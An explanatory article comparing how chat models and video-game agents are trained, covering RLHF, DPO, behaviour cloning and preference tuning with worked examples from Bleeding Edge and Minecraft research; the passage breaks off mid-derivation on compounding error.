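# Where language-model alignment methods fit game-playing agents and where they do not

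## How chat models and game agents are trained

Developers train chat models in stages. A network first learns to predict text from a very large body of human writing. Its developers then fine-tune it on selected examples of good answers and adjust it using people's judgements about which of two answers is better. These later stages are called alignment because they bring the model's behaviour closer to what its developers and users want. Some researchers now follow the same sequence with game agents, which are trained policies that receive a video game's screen images and output keyboard, mouse or gamepad actions. A policy is a function that gives the probability of each possible action, given what the agent has observed so far. A chat model is also a policy, whose actions are pieces of text.

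Alignment in a game involves more than winning. A companion character that runs ahead and kills every enemy may score very well but spoil the game for the player. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) point out that a studio may need allies, opponents, background characters or automatic testers, and that designers may want a style or strategy for which they cannot easily write a scoring rule. An agent that imitates recorded players also picks up the habits of novices and malicious players. Similarly, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a language model should have information about a misconception that half of all people hold, but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Agents may also need to avoid unnecessary actions. Google DeepMind's SIMA follows written instructions in 3D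 games, and Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* that its developers told human judges to fail any attempt that began with irrelevant actions, even if the agent then completed the task.

### The chat model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining the network receives a passage and gives a probability to every token that could come next, and training raises the probability of the token that did come next. Write $\theta$ for the network's adjustable weights, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy they produce and $y_t$ for the token at position $t$. Training then minimises the loss

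$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

The resulting network continues text, which is not the same as answering. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, revised September 2026) illustrates the difference with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with election trivia, a gambling law and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later training stages, names him, gives his dates in office and stops.

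Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to a much smaller set of prompts with good answers. Only the answer's tokens count towards the loss, so the network does not learn to write the prompts. According to Lambert, the recipe in use when ChatGPT appeared had roughly 10,000 examples, mostly written by people, while the Tülu 3 recipe had about a million, mostly generated by other models.

Examples of good answers show the network what to write. They do not show what to avoid, and comparisons do. The developers sample two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one, which is often easier than composing an ideal answer. Each such pick is a preference. To turn preferences into a training signal, developers commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$,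 and that the chance of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An answer that scores 2 points higher than another has an 88% chance of being preferred, and answers with equal scores have an even chance. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

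The developers then train a reward model $r_\phi$ to estimate these scores. It is usually the fine-tuned language model itself, with a new final layer that outputs a single number, and $\phi$ stands for its weights. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, its loss is minus the log of the sigmoid of the score difference:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss is about 0.13 when the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 when the scores are reversed. Training over many pairs moves the scores toward the order the judges gave.

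Reinforcement learning supplies the last step. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring answers more probable. The full procedure, from human judgements to tuned policy, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its objective contains a brake:

$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

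The first term is the average score of the model's answers to prompts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The second is the KL penalty, which lowers the objective as the tuned policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\,(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers that the tuned model generates. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the optimiser would push the policy towards unusual answers on which the reward model was never accurate, or collapse it onto a few high-scoring ones.

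Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and their co-workers start from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution: the best policy gives each answer its reference probability, multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and divided by a normalising sum $Z(x)$ over all possible answers. Summing over all answers is far too expensive, but solving the equation for the score gives

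$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference of two scores. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels, and the reward-model loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log \rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \log \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big), \qquad \rho_\theta(x,y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

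This is the loss for one comparison, and training minimises its average over the dataset. The prompt is $x$, the answer the judge preferred is $y_w$, and the answer the judge rejected is $y_l$. The policy in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen copy it started from. The ratio $\rho_\theta(x,y)$ is the factor by which training has changed the probability of the answer $y$. As before, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $\beta$ is the strength of the pull back towards the reference. At the first step the two policies are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, each measured against the reference. Pairs that the current policy ranks wrongly by a wide margin have the most weight in the update.

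Lambert writes that chat training has since grown more elaborate, with preference tuning now one component among several. Another is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks, for instance, a mathematical answer. Some laboratories also train a set of specialist models and then distil them into one. Lambert thinks preference tuning mainly affects style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in ability. It is therefore the natural stage to borrow for a designer who wants an agent to play in a certain style.

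### The game agent

A game agent receives frames, the successive images on the screen, and outputs the state of the controls for each one, usually ten to thirty times a second. Jelley and colleagues built a system for the console game *Bleeding Edge* that receives ten frames a second and controls twelve buttons and two joysticks. They divided each joystick's horizontal and vertical components into eleven positions each, so one action consists of sixteen separate choices. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, had an agent play Minecraft with mouse and keyboard at twenty actions a second, or 72,000 an hour.

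The counterpart of next-token prediction is behaviour cloning: training a policy to predict the actions that humans took in recorded play. For observations $o$ and actions $a$ the loss is

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t),$$

which is the pretraining loss of a language model with key presses in the place of tokens and frames in the place of text. Even the networks are related. Jelley and colleagues used a transformer of the GPT-2 type, with an image encoder in front of it and the last 32 frames, about three seconds of play, as its context. A policy cloned from general play, before any tuning towards a wanted behaviour, is a base agent.

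Text provides its own training labels because it already contains each next token. Most gameplay video does not record which keys the player pressed, so Baker and colleagues paid contractors to play with their inputs logged. They used 1,962 hours of this data to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the action at each moment of a video. Because the model can use later frames as well as earlier ones, its task is much easier than predicting what a player will do next. It identified 90.6% of key presses correctly on held-out play. The team used it to label about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video from the internet, then trained an agent to imitate the labelled actions.

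The resulting base agent could fell trees, swim, hunt and occasionally build a crafting table, at a rate of 0.19 tables an hour against 5.44 for the contractors. Trial and error alone would have been very unlikely to achieve even this modest result, because gathering one log requires sixty consecutive attack actions, and a random policy has an estimated one in $2^{60}$ chance of producing them. After fine-tuning on narrower recordings, such as the first minutes in a new world or the building of a simple house, the agent could make stone tools. Reinforcement learning on task rewards then enabled it to make diamond tools, which take a proficient player more than twenty minutes and about 24,000 actions.

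Prediction loss indicates a game agent's skill less reliably than its resemblance to the language-model loss suggests, so researchers have to test the agent by having it play. Baker and colleagues found that the loss on their contractors' recordings began to rise after seven passes through the internet data, while the agent's results in the game did not decline. Abi Raad and colleagues found at most a weak correlation between an agent's success and the probability it gave to human actions in held-out recordings, except for the most basic skills.

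A cloned policy also has to infer from recent frames what the recorded player was trying to do. Goal conditioning removes some of that guesswork by adding a goal $g$ to the policy's input, giving $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t, g)$. In SIMA the goal is a sentence. Google DeepMind collected matching pairs of instruction and play by having annotators describe recordings of free play, and by having one player tell another what to do while both watched the same screen. Most tasks take less than about ten seconds. To strengthen the instruction's effect, the researchers compute the policy's output with and without the sentence, then amplify the difference. They also had to design tests with care, because an agent that ignores the sentence can still infer the task from a scene with a knife, a board and a carrot.

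In the formula, $g$ can be text, a picture or a clip of someone else's play. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (September 2026), describes two agents that use visual goals. In MineDreamer, a Minecraft agent, one network draws an image of the wanted result and another acts to bring it about. In ROCKET-1, a planner marks a region of the screen for the controller to pursue. SIMA 2, Game-TARS and NitroGen are among the newer policies that share one set of weights across many games, and NitroGen takes no language input.

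In the preference stage, recorded play replaces the answer, and the first observation replaces the prompt, together with any earlier frames and actions that the agent receives. A trajectory $\tau$ is one sequence of observations and actions from a start point to an end point. Jelley and colleagues train a reward model on pairs of trajectories with the same loss used for chat models, $-\log\sigma(\hat r(\tau_w)-\hat r(\tau_l))$.

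Some game agents are trained in stages like those of chat models but don't end with preference training. Luo and colleagues describe Gamer, a recent agent that went through continued pretraining on about 2,400 hours of play, instruction tuning on about 1,000 annotated hours, and reinforcement learning with rewards verified by the game environment. Between the end of the first stage and the end of the last, its milestone success rate rose from 34.4% to 80.0% on one side quest held out from training and from 47.9% to 83.6% on another. The final stage is closer to reinforcement learning on math problems with checkable answers than to RLHF. A verified milestone shows that the agent advanced the quest, but not whether a player would have liked how it did so.

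### A reply scored once and a game that keeps changing

The two pipelines involve different decision problems, although so far they have looked the same apart from their data. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes preference tuning of chat models as a degenerate case of sequential decision-making. The prompt is the only state, the complete reply is the only action, and the episode ends after that action with a single numerical score. Statisticians call such a one-shot choice a bandit problem.

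One can also treat each token of the reply as an action, as Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) do in *From r to Q*. The state is then all the text so far, and each action appends a token to it. A reply takes many actions, but the current text and the chosen token fully determine the next state. The model receives the whole state as input, although the user may well have wishes that the prompt leaves out.

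A game is a partially observed decision process, and the definition in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) applies without change. At step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, which the agent cannot access. The agent receives an observation $o_t$, drawn from a distribution that depends on $s_t$, and chooses an action $a_t$ based on its history $h_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. The world then moves to a new state drawn from $P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$ and yields a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$. The aim is to maximize the expected sum of rewards over the whole run, with a discount factor $\gamma$ below one that makes later rewards count for less. The process is partially observed because the observations do not determine the state. For example, an opponent may be behind a wall, or an ally's plans may not appear on the screen. In *Bleeding Edge* the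 right joystick turns the camera, so the agent's actions also determine which part of the world it observes next.

Language agents that use tools over many turns fall between chat models and game agents. A search query or file-system command can change the environment or reveal something new about it, and the model cannot be sure of the result in advance. Designers of these agents already use the partially observed formalism. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) adds two practical limits that game researchers will recognise: the agent has only a bounded window of its own history, and it typically receives a single reward at the end.

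| | Chat reply as one choice | Chat reply token by token | Language agent with tools | Game agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action | the full reply | one token | a message or tool call | a setting of keys, mouse or sticks |
| Input to the policy | the prompt | all text so far | the task and a record of earlier turns | recent frames, sometimes a goal |
| Effect of the action | the episode ends | the text grows by that token | the tool or environment responds, perhaps unpredictably | the game moves on, partly by chance |
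| Number of actions | one | one for each token | one or more for each turn | 72,000 in an hour at 20 a second |

Chance affects what a preference means. Lambert writes the probability of a trajectory as the product of the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each change of state. In a chat, the environment's probability is always one, so two replies to the same prompt differ only in the tokens the model chose. In a game, two runs with the same key presses can end differently, so a person who prefers one recording to another may be rewarding luck.

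DPO also relies on the simpler case. Rafailov, Hejna and their colleagues extend it from whole replies to single tokens, and their derivation assumes that each action has only one possible result and that the two trajectories start in the same state. Two answers to one prompt automatically meet both conditions. In commercial games, even a shared starting state takes work to arrange. Abi Raad and colleagues loaded saved games to get repeatable scenarios, but still found it difficult to return an agent to exactly the same state.

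## The case for training game agents like language models

Engineers usually train agents for 3D games by reinforcement learning, using a reward designed for the task. Jelley and colleagues object that such a reward takes careful design and that the method is hard to scale to robust agents that can handle new tasks. Large language models are much more general, but they struggle to act in complex environments. Some developers still use one to control the game character. Jelley and colleagues instead propose training game agents with the procedure used for language models, which they expect to make the agents more general, more robust and better aligned.

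The team, from Microsoft Research and the University of Edinburgh, first published its paper in June 2024 as a report of an experiment. The version of 28 December 2025 is a position paper that presents the experiment as a proof of concept. Liu, Lou and colleagues propose a similar roadmap in *Position* for what they call foundation agents. Its steps are collecting or generating large interactive datasets, then self-supervised pretraining and adaptation, and finally aligning knowledge and values with language models.

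The proposal addresses a weakness in training agents by imitation. Jelley, Cao and colleagues write in *Aligning Agents like LLMs*, the website that accompanies their paper, that a larger network and more recordings improve an agent's knowledge of the game but don't enable it to tell expert behaviour from novice behaviour. They see the same weakness in pretrained language models. If the two problems are alike, the remedy that worked for chat may also work for games.

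### A choice of three jump pads

Jelley and colleagues wanted an agent that always went to one particular jump pad in *Bleeding Edge*, a team game with four players on each side. On the map they used, each team starts on its own small island, which has three jump pads that launch players towards different parts of the main island. A player appears at one of four nearby points, and an optimal agent takes about ten seconds to cross the island to a pad. Human players use all three pads, so an agent that imitates them does too. An agent pressing buttons at random never reached any of them.

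The team pretrained a policy with 103 million weights for roughly one pass over 71,940 individual recordings from 8,788 matches, or 9,875 hours of play. The game's servers had stored the players' controller inputs, so nobody had to infer key presses from video as Baker and colleagues did for Minecraft. In 1,000 runs from the starting points, the base agent reached a pad 56% of the time and favoured the middle one, as human players do.

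Jelley and colleagues think the failures came largely from differences between the recordings and the test. The recordings showed all thirteen characters, many with altered costumes, while the test used only the Ninja. The agent also began each test with an empty context, whereas in training its context included the opening animation and earlier play.

Supervised fine-tuning used 300 successful recordings of the Ninja, 100 for each of the three pads, each cut when the player reached the pad. After less than an hour of this further training, the agent reached a pad in 89% of runs and spread its runs more evenly across the three.

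To test whether the year of general play had helped, the team trained a new network of the same size on the 300 recordings alone. It missed every pad in about 20% of runs, compared with about 10% for the pretrained agent. It also varied its choice of pad much less. Fewer than 10% of its runs ended at the left-hand pad, compared with over 30% for the pretrained agent, even though both had learned from the same balanced set. Smaller networks, with 4 million and 25 million weights, failed even more often.

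The two agents also handled mistakes differently. After running past a pad and hitting the wall behind it, the pretrained agent could turn round and go back, although none of the 300 recordings showed this. The agent without pretraining kept running into the wall, since moving forward was the most common action in the only data it had. This observation is anecdotal, but it illustrates why data from general play may be useful, because clean demonstrations contain no examples of recovery.

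### Preferences from a written rule

The fine-tuned agent then played 2,400 runs, 1,000 for training reward models and 1,400 for testing them. A program, not a person, ranked the runs. It put runs that reached the wanted pad first, then runs that reached another pad, then runs that reached none, and within each group it preferred shorter runs. The team turned this ranking into preferences by comparing every run with every other. Since $n$ runs give $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, 1,000 runs yield about 500,000 comparisons, and 100 comparisons need only about fifteen runs.

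The reward model reuses the fine-tuned policy's transformer, with its weights fixed. It passes a run through the transformer and takes the 1,024 numbers produced at each time step. A small network reduces these to three numbers per step, and a second network combines the results from up to 100 steps into a single score. Trained on about 100 comparisons, the reward model agreed with the rule on more than 90% of the held-out pairs. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could label that many comparisons in under an hour. With 500,000 comparisons, the model agreed with the rule on essentially all of the held-out pairs.

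As a control, the team replaced the transformer with a fixed random projection of each frame. The resulting reward models were less accurate at every dataset size and varied widely between training runs. For the right-hand pad, their accuracy fell with more data to about 20%, well below the 50% expected by chance. The researchers suspect that these models had learned to favour short runs from one starting point, where 84% of the successful right-going runs began.

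Jelley and colleagues conclude that imitation gives the agent a representation of the game that also helps predict preferences, as language-model researchers have found for text. Their control, a random projection, supports this only in part. At each step, the agent's transformer also uses earlier frames, while the random projection receives a single frame and produces half as many numbers. Some of the transformer's advantage may come from memory and size. A transformer of the same shape with random weights would have been a closer comparison.

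### A day of reinforcement learning

The last stage used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm from 1992. The agent plays a run $\tau$, the reward model gives it a score $\hat r(\tau)$, and the update to the policy's weights follows the direction

$$\hat r(\tau)\,\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t),$$

averaged over a batch of sixteen runs. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ points towards weights that make an action more probable, so a high score strengthens every action in the run equally, including any that did not help. Language-model researchers have found this method adequate when the only reward comes at the end of a reply.

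The size of the score matters more at this stage than it did in training the reward model, because REINFORCE multiplies its update by the score. Preferences determine only differences between scores, and the scores' overall scale is arbitrary. The team therefore rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest values in the training runs. They call this step crucial and say others often overlook it.

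Training consisted of 9,600 runs and 600 updates. It took about a day because the game had to run at normal speed. The team trained only the output layers, which turn the transformer's result into button and joystick probabilities. They also tried a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the fine-tuned one, but found it unnecessary, probably because the policy could not drift far with the rest of the network fixed.

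The task may also have made the penalty unnecessary. A reward model that agrees almost completely with the rule leaves an optimiser little to exploit. The researchers also wanted the agent to settle on a single pad, so collapse onto one kind of output was not a danger. An agent with all its layers trained on a vaguer preference might well need the penalty. Jelley and colleagues suggest adding one, or collecting new preferences on the faulty behaviour, if an agent starts to earn high scores for play that nobody wants.

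When the left-hand pad was the target, the procedure worked with every reward model, even the one trained on 100 comparisons. More accurate reward models generally gave better results. Most agents needed nearly all of the 600 updates.

The agent's success rate reached only about 40% after the same day of training when the target was the right-hand pad. The two tasks look equally hard, so the researchers checked where the fine-tuned agent's successful runs had started. Runs to the left-hand pad came fairly evenly from all four starting points, but only 1% of runs to the right-hand pad came from the two starting points on the right.

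If about 30% of all runs ended at the right-hand pad, an agent starting on the right got there roughly once in 170 attempts, and one starting on the left more than half the time. REINFORCE can strengthen only what the agent does, and the half of training runs that started on the right produced almost no examples of the wanted behaviour. An agent that always succeeded from the left and never from the right would score 50%, so a result near 40% is consistent with the agent having learned almost entirely from the left.

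Fine-tuning had made the agent more reliable but contributed to the problem by reducing the variety of its routes. When the team skipped fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base agent, the results for left and right were more alike. However, the agent improved more slowly and its final success rates were lower.

To fix this, they added a stage between the reward model and reinforcement learning, called preference fine-tuning. The reward model scores the recorded runs it was trained on, and the agent imitates the top 20% (200 runs out of 1,000). This requires no new play and took under an hour of computing. It resembles one round of Reinforced Self-Training, in which a language model learns from its own best outputs. Preference fine-tuning improved later training for both pads and every reward model. With 500,000 comparisons, the agents then reached their assigned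 pad, left or right, in nearly all runs within the same one-day budget.

Jelley and colleagues attribute the repair to the agent producing more of the preferred behaviour, and so earning more reward, when online training begins. The agent probably learned a general tendency to head for the right-hand pad and applied it from places where it had seldom done so before. The selected runs could not have included many examples from the right-hand starting points, because at the rates above, the 1,000 recorded runs contained only about three successes from there.

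### What the ten-second task left out

The experiment shows that the stages work together in a commercial 3D game, from screen images to controller output. The case is easy, though, because runs last about ten seconds and never exceed 100 actions, a program generates the preferences, and the researchers want the same outcome whatever else is happening in the match.

The most important detail for this argument is that the preferences were synthetic. Designers turn to human judgements when they cannot write down what they want, but here the researchers had a program that ranked the runs, and it could have supplied a reward directly. An agent that already reached the target pad in about 30% of runs would probably have learned from that reward too. The experiment therefore tests whether a reward model can recover a known rule from screen images, not whether it can capture a designer's sense of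 style. Jelley and colleagues say that real feedback will generally be necessary and may be noisy.

The experiment also covered a small range of situations. If the first observation corresponds to a prompt, as the researchers propose, then four starting points on one island amount to a handful of prompts. These all had the same right answer, because the team trained separate agents for the left-hand and right-hand pads. A chat model has to apply what it learned from preferences to questions outside its preference data, but the experiment did not require the agent to do anything similar.

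Two practical conditions were also unusually favourable. The researchers had over a year's worth of recorded play from the game they were studying, which many developers would lack, though Jelley and colleagues suggest that a model trained on similar games might fill the gap. The tasks were short enough to repeat thousands of times a day, even though the game could not run faster than real time. If each run had lasted ten minutes instead of ten seconds, 9,600 runs would have taken one machine more than two months.

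### The argument in seven premises

Success with jump pads supports the broader proposal only if the conditions that make the method work for chat also hold in games. Jelley and colleagues do not list those conditions, but their argument depends on at least the seven below. If one fails, the method may still work but require more resources, or it may work only for short tasks or only with some algorithms.

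1. The base agent already has the wanted behaviour in its repertoire. It need not show it often, but it has to show it often enough for training to find. If a fraction $p$ of runs contain the behaviour, the chance that a batch of sixteen includes at least one example is $1-(1-p)^{16}$. That is 99.7% for $p=0.3$ and only 15% for $p=0.01$. Chat training is in a good position here, because a model pretrained on a large part of human writing has met most styles of answer. In *Bleeding Edge* the human recordings contained plenty of runs to every pad, and the trouble with the right-hand pad arose where the fine-tuned agent rarely produced the one wanted.

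2. What the designer wants does not depend on unstated circumstances. The Bradley–Terry score $r(x,y)$ depends on the prompt and the answer alone. If something outside the prompt would change the judge's mind, the same pair can receive opposite labels, and the reward model will learn an average of the two. Chat users can reduce this problem by writing down what they need. The jump-pad experiment avoided it by fixing the target in advance, although in a real match the best pad may depend on where the opponents are.

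3. Judges can compare outputs cheaply and consistently. Preference training allows for occasional mistakes, but it treats all judgements as readings of one underlying scale. The program that ranked the jump-pad runs was a better judge than any person on both counts, since it cost almost nothing and never contradicted itself. The reward model's 90% accuracy from 100 comparisons is therefore a result for perfect labels.

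4. Judges see what matters. A person who compares two chat replies has the prompt and both texts in full, even if checking the facts takes further work. The ranking program knew which pad the agent had reached and how long it had taken, and these facts settled every comparison. The reward model had only the frames, but a run to a jump pad leaves clear traces on the screen. A preference that turns on something outside the picture would give it much less to learn from.

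5. One score per output is enough to learn from. REINFORCE gives every action in a run the same credit. Good actions appear more often in high-scoring runs than in low-scoring ones, so over many runs their probabilities rise and the accidents average out. This worked for runs of up to 100 actions. At ten actions a second, a ten-minute match contains 6,000, and a single verdict at the end has to inform all of them.

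6. Developers can compute the probability of an output and shift it directly. For a language model, the probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities. The sixteen separate controls of the *Bleeding Edge* agent allow the same calculation for each action. If $a_t^{(i)}$ is the setting of control $i$ at time $t$ and $h_t$ is the recent history the agent receives, then

   $$\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{16} \log \pi_\theta\big(a_t^{(i)} \mid h_t\big).$$

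The probability of a whole run depends on both the policy's action probabilities and the game's rules, but the rules do not depend on the policy's weights, so they drop out of the gradient. REINFORCE and DPO both need the action probabilities, which may be harder to get from an agent whose controls are not a list of options with probabilities.

7. The model has time to reason before it acts. Chat models can write out intermediate steps before they give an answer, and a user will usually wait. An agent that receives ten frames a second has a tenth of a second for each action if it is to keep up. Jelley and colleagues stayed with 103 million weights for this reason among others. They thought a larger network might perform better, but it would also have slowed the online training and made it harder for the finished agent to act in real time.

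## Whether imitation has already taught the wanted behaviour

Preference training strengthens behaviour that the agent already produces, so its results depend heavily on what the base agent learned from recorded play. Language-model researchers have argued about a strong version of this idea since *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named it the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. *LIMA* argues that if alignment is mostly about style, a fairly small set of examples should be enough.

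"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" reports fine-tuning a pretrained model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts and answers, without any preference training. Three quarters of the examples came from online communities such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. On 300 new prompts, crowd workers rated the model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. The result was weaker on safety. With 13 examples of refusals in its training data, the model answered 80% of 30 sensitive prompts safely, but only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit.

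### Selecting a behaviour and needing little data

The hypothesis claims both that tuning selects a behaviour the model already has and that tuning needs little data. Either claim can be false while the other is true. A few examples can teach something new if it is simple, such as an unfamiliar key binding. A model may also need a lot of training before it consistently does something it is already able to do. The jump-pad agents in *Bleeding Edge* could reach every pad before preference training, but they still played 9,600 practice runs.

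Later work on language models has limited both claims. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) object that earlier studies showed that superficial methods can partly align a model but did not measure how much of alignment is superficial. They define superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from changing only its final linear layer, and find that this is not enough for mathematical reasoning. What the jump-pad agents gained from reinforcement learning would nearly meet this strict definition, because the training changed only their output layers.

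Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, think the final layer is an arbitrary place to draw the line. They measure instead how much information one has to add to a model before it performs a task well:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the score to reach and $\theta$ is the model's weights. $P$ is a program that can use those weights, and its length in bits includes any prompt, training examples or new weights it contains. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the team searched for short programs that work, whose lengths give an upper bound.

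The pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on a test of school mathematics, but a program of only 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest of them, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. This supports the claim about selection, because such a short program could hardly teach a model arithmetic. The smaller SmolLM3 levelled off at 58.4% and needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to get there. The version of SmolLM3 that had gone through its developers' full post-training reached 82.8% and gained little from programs longer than 10,000 bits. Post-training thus made the ability easy to reach with a short program and raised the highest score, although Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that the post-training data included training problems for this same test.

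Their definition also accounts for critics' finding that performance often keeps improving well beyond a few examples. A small amount of information may be enough for a good score, while the last few points require far more. Similarly, a game designer who wants an ally to stay near the player most of the time may need much less data than one who wants it never to run ahead.

### A tuned goal for a frozen Minecraft agent

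The most direct test of the hypothesis on game agents is *Preference Goal Tuning* (Zhao, Lian and colleagues, 2024, revised in 2026), which used two Minecraft policies, GROOT and STEVE-1. Both turn a goal into a vector, a list of numbers that steers the policy. The researchers froze the weights of the policy $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ and trained only the vector $g$.

The procedure starts by turning an ordinary prompt, such as a clip or a sentence, into a goal vector $g$. The agent plays about 100 runs with $g$, and the researchers use human judgments or the game's rewards to sort good runs from bad. They pair the good runs with the bad ones and adjust $g$ with a DPO loss over whole trajectories. They can then collect new runs with the updated vector and repeat. Results kept improving for up to three rounds. The main experiments used game rewards, so the labels were probably cleaner than human labels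 would be.

Across 17 tasks, the average relative gain was 72.0% for GROOT and 81.6% for STEVE-1. These averages slightly overstate the typical gain. One GROOT task improved by 517%, for example, because its success rate rose from just 1.2% to 7.4%. The median gain was 34% for GROOT and 30% for STEVE-1, excluding two STEVE-1 tasks that have no percentage gain because the policy scored zero before and after tuning.

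Zhao and colleagues also tested the agents under changed conditions, with new worlds, starting points, terrain, tools or object positions. GROOT gained 73.8% and STEVE-1 gained 36.9% in these tests, and tuning the goal did 13.4% better than fine-tuning the whole policy. They suggest that full fine-tuning overfits the policy to details of the training worlds. In a separate test on wood collection, they tuned goals from five different starting prompts, and every tuned goal outperformed the best human-chosen prompt.

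Imitating only the good runs often failed to improve GROOT's score. On one task, GROOT scored 42.0 before tuning, 57.2 after preference tuning of the goal and 18.2 after behaviour cloning on the good runs. On two others, cloning lowered the score slightly, from 4.91 to 4.76 and from 48.3 to 45.4, while preference tuning raised both. When cloning could change all the weights, the score on the first task was even lower, at 15.0.

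Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that cloning cannot penalise common but poor behaviour. Successful runs contain many aimless steps, and cloning makes those more likely along with the useful ones. If the agent wanders for a while in nearly every run, good or bad, cloning the good runs teaches it to wander. When training compares good runs with bad ones, the wandering appears in both and largely cancels, so the update concentrates on what differed. This explains why cloning might not help, but it doesn't fully explain why one score fell by more than half. With so few runs, the agent may also have copied actions specific to the worlds in which it succeeded.

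In *Bleeding Edge*, by contrast, imitating the top 20% of runs helped every agent. The two results are probably compatible. Runs to the left-hand and right-hand pads in *Bleeding Edge* take different routes, so selecting the best runs removes most of the unwanted actions. Two attempts to chop wood may look alike until the last moment, so selecting the best ones may remove fewer unwanted actions.

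Preference Goal Tuning is good evidence that tuning can select behaviour a policy already has. The weights stayed fixed, so the frozen policy must have been capable of the better behaviour, given the right input. The evidence that a small amount of data is enough is narrower. The 1,000 examples in *LIMA* improved answers to all kinds of prompts, whereas Preference Goal Tuning used about 100 runs per round to produce a vector for a single task, and a new task needs a new vector. Tuning also could not supply behaviour the policy lacked, as the two zeros for STEVE-1 show.

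Sometimes a text instruction is enough to select a behaviour that a model has already learned by imitation. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained Open-P2P, a family of open models that play 3D games with keyboard and mouse. In a *Quake* maze whose door opens only after the player has pressed three red buttons, the models often missed a button, although they were able to press them. The instruction "press the red button" raised the success rate substantially for every model size, though each condition had only five runs. The models follow only simple instructions that resemble those in their training data, so instructions would not help a designer with a subtle preference.

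### Small errors in long runs

An agent may have learned the right behaviour and still fail to keep it up. In behaviour cloning, the policy learns from situations that human players got into, but in play it faces situations that its own actions produce. After a small mistake, it may reach a situation that few recordings contain, choose badly again and drift further from what the humans did, a problem called compounding error.

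Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad it can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose that the agent errs with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is in familiar situations, and that every step spent off course costs at most 1. In the worst case it never gets back. An error at step $t$ of a run of $T$ steps then costs up to $T-t+1$, and the expected loss is at most

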